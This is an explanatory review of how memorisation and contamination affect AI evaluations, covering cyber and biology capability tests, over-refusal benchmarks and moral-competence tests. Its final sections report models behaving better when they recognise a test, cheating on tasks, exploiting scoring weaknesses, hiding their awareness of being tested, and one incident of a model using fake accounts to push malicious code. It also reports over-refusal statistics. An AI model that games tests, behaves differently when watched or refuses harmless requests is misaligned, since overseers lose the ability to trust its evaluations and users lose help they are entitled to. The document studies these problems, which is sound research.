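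Open problems are also an unusual sample of questions. People choose them because they have no known answer, so a model can't recall a complete solution. Most everyday questions have been answered many times, so a model can recall an answer, and doing so is often sensible.

To estimate how often models recall everyday answers, researchers would need a representative sample of questions and a way to tell how the model reached each answer. The influence scores that Ruis and colleagues used come closest to providing the latter, but they require access to the training data.

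## Can tests of dangerous capabilities be trusted?

Developers and governments test models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's computers. The results help them decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer usually sets a *threshold* in advance, a level of ability at which it will assess the model further or add protections. Every company in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats.

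These judgements can delay a model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one level above its earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first. A test that overstates a model's ability can therefore delay useful work, and one that understates it can lead a company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

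### When recall is dangerous

Opening locks can serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. A model that recites a web page on how to open a common lock helps a burglar as much as one that works out the method. So when the knowledge itself is dangerous, a test should give recalled answers full credit.

The model does have to recall the knowledge, though, and not just the answer key. If a multiple-choice test has leaked, a model may have memorised that the answer to question 12 is C without being able to explain how to open the lock. The burglar could also have found the web page without the model, so researchers often measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone.

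Opening a lock that nobody has described requires new problem-solving. If a test of that ability uses locks described in the training data, recalled answers will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

A test can also miss an ability. Two models may both get nearly full marks on a set of familiar questions about locks, even though only one could find a way into an unfamiliar building. Getting in would require the model to decide what to try, notice what failed and keep going for hours. The questions don't test this, because each has a known form and one right answer.

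### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons already make this kind of distinction. Its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could in effect replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

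Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was at CB-1 but not at the higher level, CB-2. It had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, and its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) also places Opus 5.5 at CB-1. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

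These levels affect who can use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The two levels classify the weapon rather than the model's reasoning, so they correspond only roughly to recall and novel composition. Helping a beginner with a known weapon may require more than recall, because the beginner's particular mistakes may not appear in any textbook. An expert developing a new weapon relies mostly on familiar methods, so a model could be very useful to the project through recall alone.

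CB-2 is also harder to test. Evaluators can compare a model's answers about known weapons with what experts know, but nobody has an answer key for a weapon that does not exist, and writing one would be dangerous. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the model does on harmless research problems. They also cannot assume that models only repeat what they have memorised, because Claude has helped produce new mathematics.

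### How a contaminated score can affect a safety decision

OpenAI's equivalent of these rules is its *Preparedness Framework*, which includes the Critical level. In the article that retired SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of the framework. The industry had used the benchmark to measure this progress since 2024, but OpenAI's audit showed that models could recite some of its solutions.

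A simple model shows what this does to a score. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share *r* of the problems and always gets those right, and solves a share *a* of the others. Its score is:

score = r + (1 − r) · a

If a model has memorised 40% of the problems (*r*) and solves 70% of the rest (*a*), its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. A developer with a threshold of 80% would add safeguards, although the model solves only 70% of the problems it has not memorised. If the previous model had memorised the same 40% but solved only half of the rest, it would have scored 70%. Accuracy on the problems not memorised would then have risen by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%, but the score by only 12.

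Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, and it can also hide how fast models are improving. The second error is more dangerous if a developer uses the trend to predict when the next model will cross a threshold. In the six months before the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The benchmark's faulty tests probably explain part of the slow rise. OpenAI doesn't report that any decision about safeguards went wrong because of the benchmark, and it also uses other evidence.

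When OpenAI assessed Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI then built a private version from 20 more recent serious flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time on this set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. ThaiCERT gives a figure of about 12% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

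The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop from 100% to 39% does not show that 61 points of the public score came from memory. Comparing the two models on the new set is more useful because both faced the same flaws, but it is still a rough measure, with only 20 flaws, all in the same piece of software.

OpenAI based its judgement on more than these scores. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against such targets when given a general goal. Simple recitation would meet neither condition. Experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. No training text could have described those flaws, though Astra may have used familiar methods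 to find them.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models do well on written tests of biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to suit the experts' specialities. Two studies from February 2026 examined how much of this ability people can use.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems to solve at a computer, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The researchers assigned another 47, who had scientific training and could program, to use either models or only the internet for longer tasks.

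Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about 3.5 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with them, so the novices' answers did not reflect everything the models could do.

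The one exception among the eight benchmarks was a virology task in which all the novices had the key published paper. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a reliable difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed much of the advantage of using a model. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding existing knowledge, which is still a concern when that knowledge is itself dangerous. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

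Contamination affected the human participants too. A few found questions from two of the public benchmarks posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants worked independently in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. They had safety training but no technical instruction. The main outcome was how many completed the three central tasks.

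| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of its members reached that stage. A combined analysis, which they planned only after seeing the data, estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

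The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The written study probably found a larger effect because it tested a different kind of work. Newer models do not explain the difference, since both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Laboratory work depends on manual technique and on judging whether something looks right, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models also often gave wrong technical details on one of the harder tasks, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors.

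The trial measures whether a model's answers help people in practice, which matters more for this hazard than where the answers came from. Poor results in the laboratory do not show that the models were only reciting, because a model could reason its way to excellent advice that a beginner could not carry out.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The result also does not contradict Anthropic's CB-1 judgements, because those concern much newer models and people with a basic technical background, whereas nobody in the trial had more than two weeks' practical experience in the relevant techniques.

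### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In its earlier ranges, the designers included a weak route for models to find, and they probably built it from weaknesses that many people have written about.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. The models received a goal and network access but no instructions on how to proceed.

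| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model could not have memorised a route that the designers did not know, so this is fairly good evidence of problem-solving. The models may still have combined familiar techniques in a new way.

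The range was easier than AISI had intended because a mistake in the network setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens the evidence that the models could get through all of the planned defences. It does not make recall more likely, because AISI had not planned that route either.

The result had other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not represent the public versions. No human or AI defenders were watching the network, which was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. The software was also missing recent security updates.

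Twelve successes out of twelve show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into this network reliably. A model that succeeded only three times in four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts. But all the attempts were on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

Shorter tests had shown a much smaller difference between the models than AISI's range, where one model always succeeded and the other never did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on three groups of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, 100% and 52%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51%. Two of these groups were too easy to separate the models well.

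A short time limit would also have hidden the difference. GPT-6 Astra needed at least 42.6 hours in half of its successful runs, so a 24-hour test would have missed at least half of them.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI describes the network that the same model broke into as hardened. Both findings may be right, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and a network without active defenders is easier to attack. Anyone comparing such results with a threshold needs to know which defences were present. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

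### What the remedies rule out

Evaluators have several ways to make recall less likely, or to test more directly for harm.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Training on marked copies, if developers filter them out | Unmarked copies and reworded questions remain | Very low |
| Private items | Recall of the questions from public web pages | Questions leak, or resemble public ones | Experts' time to write and grade them |
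| Fresh tasks | Recall of anything published after training ended | Familiar methods still work, and difficulty varies | New tasks for each generation of models |
| Human trials | Mistaking good written answers for practical help | Too few people succeed to give a clear result | Months of work by many people |

A *canary string* is a unique run of characters that test makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. It is worth adding because it takes little effort, but it doesn't help developers find semantic duplicates, which don't contain the string. Password protection, which OpenAI also recommends, keeps out programs that collect web pages but doesn't stop people from copying the questions elsewhere.

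OpenAI calls privately written tests "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Independent reviewers found faults in SWE-bench Pro partly because many of its tasks were public. With a private test, the public depends on the evaluator to disclose problems, as AISI did with its setup error. One compromise is to let a few independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

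Fresh tasks suit cybersecurity well because researchers keep disclosing new flaws. But the tasks age quickly, since a flaw disclosed in August may be in the training data of a model released the next spring. The evaluator then has to write a new set and also test an older model on it to find out whether the difficulty has changed.

Human trials take the most time and labour. Participants in the laboratory trial spent a total of roughly 22,600 hours in the lab, and the results appeared about six months after the trial ended. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot run such a trial before each release, but it could run one occasionally to check how well quicker written tests predict what people can do.

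Removing familiar questions does not always improve a test. If the concern is that a model will explain how to make a known weapon, a test with only new problems could miss the hazard, because a model might fail all of them and still recite the dangerous text. Evaluators therefore need some questions about existing knowledge and some that nobody has answered before, and they need to score the two kinds separately. An average could hide the danger of a model that does badly on new problems but can recite everything a beginner would need.

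## Does good behaviour in a safety test carry over?

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves, rather than whether it has dangerous capabilities, when someone asks for help with a crime, wants moral advice or leaves it a chance to cheat. A model may pass such a test because it judged the case correctly, or because it learned a response to familiar wording. The score would be the same either way, but the reason could affect how the model behaves in a new situation.

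Refusals often have a fixed form, like the stock phrases linguists study. In one 2023 test, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The wording alone doesn't show that the decision was automatic, because people also use stock phrases to announce decisions they have thought about. So researchers have to find out what triggers the refusal.

### Alarming words in harmless questions

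*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), how to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts made through small changes, such as replacing the Python process with a person. A model that refuses whenever a question contains the word "kill" will do well on the harmful questions and badly on the harmless ones.

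Meta's Llama 2 came close to this. With its original *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request, it fully or partly refused every harmful question. But it also fully refused 38% of the harmless ones and partly refused another 22%. When the researchers asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, it replied that it could not suggest harmful activities, then listed safe ways to pass the time. It had evidently interpreted the phrase correctly, yet the word "killing" still triggered a refusal.

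Röttger and colleagues call this *lexical overfitting*, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. They suspect that "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety training, but could not check because Meta had not published the data. Without the system prompt, full refusals of harmless questions fell to 14%, and the model still refused every harmful question at least in part, so much of the extra caution had no benefit on this test.

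Researchers can make the same mistake when they score the answers. One program counted any reply starting with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, including GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster, which began with condolences.

These models are old, and GPT-4 was already much more selective, refusing 8% of the harmless questions and all but one of the harmful ones. The method is still useful because it varies the danger while keeping the wording similar. Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses but that a good score does not prove general strength.

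A stock phrase can also influence the decision that follows it. Wang and colleagues, who found that a model's opening words affect its mathematics, ran XSTest on the base model OLMo-3 7B and started each reply with a stock apology. The model then refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The apology seems to have prompted refusal whether or not the request was harmful.

### Fourteen replies to 8,019 requests

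Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a way that would support someone in distress. They collected 8,019 requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, and paired each with one of 14 handwritten replies, an average of more than 570 requests per reply. Each reply contains a gentle refusal, a calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help and a supportive ending. They used 7,019 of the pairs for fine-tuning.

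The fine-tuned model refused nearly all of 500 new requests from the same five areas, while the original model refused 91%. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests covering 44 kinds of harm, the original model helped with 17.1% of the requests and the fine-tuned model helped with none. Rewording the requests in 19 ways made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model's results.

On XSTest, however, it refused only 17.0% of the harmful questions, while the original model refused 59.0%. The table shows the results with three system prompts. The last column is the difference between the two refusal rates, which would be zero for a model that refused everything or nothing.

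| Model and system prompt | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, none | 13.2% | 59.0% | 45.8 |
| Original, "You are a helpful assistant" | 12.4% | 63.0% | 50.6 |
| Original, detailed PsychoSafe instructions | 24.0% | 78.5% | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuned, none | 3.6% | 17.0% | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuned, "You are a helpful assistant" | 4.8% | 15.0% | 10.2 |
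| Fine-tuned, detailed PsychoSafe instructions | 9.2% | 26.5% | 17.3 |

On this test, fine-tuning made the model less selective about what it refused. It refused fewer harmless questions, so, as Barmina and colleagues point out, it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But it also refused far fewer harmful ones, and the difference between the two rates shrank.

The researchers blame the narrow, template-based training data and suggest that the model treats XSTest's harmful questions as outside its scope. Subject matter alone cannot explain this, since killing a person clearly falls under violence, and the model had handled many other kinds of harm on SORRY-Bench. The model may instead have learned to recognise the phrasing of requests in publicly available safety datasets. SORRY-Bench and the training data both draw on such datasets, and 37 of the benchmark's 440 requests also appeared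 in the training data. The researchers left these out of the scores, but reworded duplicates may have remained. The result would then resemble the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found, in which training improved scores on one benchmark but not on a related one.

The exact figures are uncertain because a small language model labelled which XSTest replies were refusals. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this, it labelled only 73% of one model's replies to harmful questions as refusals, although people had classed them all as full or partial refusals. A supportive reply that never plainly says no might be especially easy to misclassify. Scoring errors could therefore explain some of the 42-point fall, though probably not all of it.

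The template also caused problems within the five areas. The fine-tuned model's replies scored 3.4 out of 5 for how well they fitted the request, down from 3.9. Barmina and colleagues found that the model sometimes treated a factual question as a crisis, or answered a victim or witness as if they were planning the crime.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Moral advice raises the same problem. In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether models understand moral questions. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by one co-author's university, they distinguish *moral performance*, giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, giving them because of the considerations that matter morally.

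One obstacle is the *facsimile problem*, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

Models have probably memorised many of the classic moral dilemmas, because these appear in so many textbooks and web pages. UAB Reporter says that models have memorised standard moral test questions and experts' comments on them, though its claim that they have "essentially memorized the entire internet" is an exaggeration.

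Haas and colleagues propose three kinds of test:

- *New cases.* The questions should be unfamiliar and designed so that the expected answer is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination that makes a father also a half-brother. A model that reacts to familiar patterns might mistake this for incest.
- *The same case in different forms.* Some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.
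- *Changed details.* Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the first change and ignore the second.

Both halves of the last test are necessary. A model that condemns every lie would rightly ignore the day of the week but wrongly condemn the surprise party. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a model picks out the same morally important features after changes that should not matter. Nobody needs to decide the right answer in advance, but a model applying a rigid formula could also give stable results.

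Moral norms also vary between cultures, and Haas and colleagues accept that no clever question can solve this. A model may have learned only the most common answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models matched people's judgements when most people agreed, but did not reflect the variety of views when people disagreed. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

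### Beyond the verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies of models' moral abilities. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 96% used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. About half asked for reasons, but none checked whether those reasons had led to the verdict.

They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so matching a supposedly correct answer is usually the wrong standard. Instead, a reasonable agent should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes should be understandable.

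The PsychoSafe training shows why a written justification is weak evidence by itself. To create reasoning examples for fine-tuning, Barmina and colleagues showed another model each request with its handwritten reply, then had it write a line of thought. The fine-tuned model therefore practised writing plausible reasons for answers that someone had already chosen.

Nearly all the studies in the review also used short cases that contained little except the morally important facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps models. They first gave six models 12 published moral cases and had about 590 people compare the models' answers with each other and with answers from members of the public. They then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words.

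They gave each model a score β, with the public's answers at zero. The probability that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the public's is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 at identifying the morally important features of the published cases, which means that judges preferred its answer about 53% of the time. On the new stories it scored −0.35, which means they preferred its answer about 41% of the time. In the first experiment, none of the six models did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills. In the second, three did significantly worse at identifying the important features, and two did significantly worse at deciding how much each feature mattered. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

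The drop could have come from the unfamiliar stories, the distracting details or both, because Kilov and colleagues changed them together. They also chose the best of several human answers for each case, so they compared the models with better answers than a typical person would give. In the second experiment, even professional philosophers did no better than the public.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be much better. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites readers to check by asking one about any moral problem. Such conversations can show that a model performs well, but they are weaker evidence of competence, because a model could give an impressive answer by drawing on what many people have written about similar problems.

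### Recognising a test

A model may recognise from the text of a safety test that it is probably being tested. This is called *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during simulated tasks for signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected a specific choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

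Anthropic's models can recognise tests, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

Models do not always mention that they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so a search of its written reasoning would have missed most cases in which it recognised a test. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests suggest several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

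None of these figures measures how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour. As cheema objects, Anthropic's report gives little idea whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. One way to measure this is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, much as XSTest changes a few words in a question.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

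Fable 5.2 had cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a set of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited weaknesses in the scoring on a coding task that nobody had built as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it involved only one trap and one ordinary task. Still, it is direct evidence that good behaviour in obvious tests may not carry over to less obvious ones.

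As a simplified example, suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or 9.7%, but it would cheat 34% of the time in ordinary use.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between generations of models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when evaluators investigated a serious incident from an AISI test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being evaluated. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons,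 that real people were part of a simulation.

### When a routine refusal is enough

A refusal can be useful without fresh reasoning. A pharmacist who never sells a certain drug without a prescription doesn't have to weigh the ethics of each sale, and the rule may work better than individual judgement because a persuasive customer cannot talk the pharmacist out of it. A model that always refuses a known kind of dangerous request could be reliable in the same way.

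The PsychoSafe results allow a rough estimate of when such a routine is worth having. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the original model failed to refuse 9.4% of the requests from the five areas and 37% of XSTest's harmful questions. The fine-tuned model missed practically none of the first group but 85% of the second. If u is the share of dangerous requests that resemble the second group, the two models miss:

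original: 9.4% × (1 − u) + 37% × u

fine-tuned: 85% × u

If u is 5%, the original model misses about 10.8% of dangerous requests and the fine-tuned one 4.3%. The two models miss the same share when u is about 16%, and above that the fine-tuned model misses more. The calculation relies on the uncertain XSTest scores and assumes that all misses are equally harmful and that u is fixed. But people who want harmful help may keep trying until a request works.

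Barmina and colleagues recommend their method for specialised services, such as crisis support, where operators know which risks to expect. Even there, the routine has to recognise the right cases, because treating a victim as an offender could do harm. Elsewhere, an unnecessary refusal often does little harm, and Röttger and colleagues think some are acceptable if they make a model significantly safer.

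A routine is much less adequate for an agent that works alone on varied tasks. Snoswell and colleagues argue that an agent has to reason about new moral considerations as they arise, unless developers can restrict it tightly enough to foresee them all. For example, an agent clearing space on a hospital's computer might find the only copy of a patient's records. The instruction to delete old files contains no alarming words, so having learned to refuse requests with such words would not stop the agent from deleting the records.
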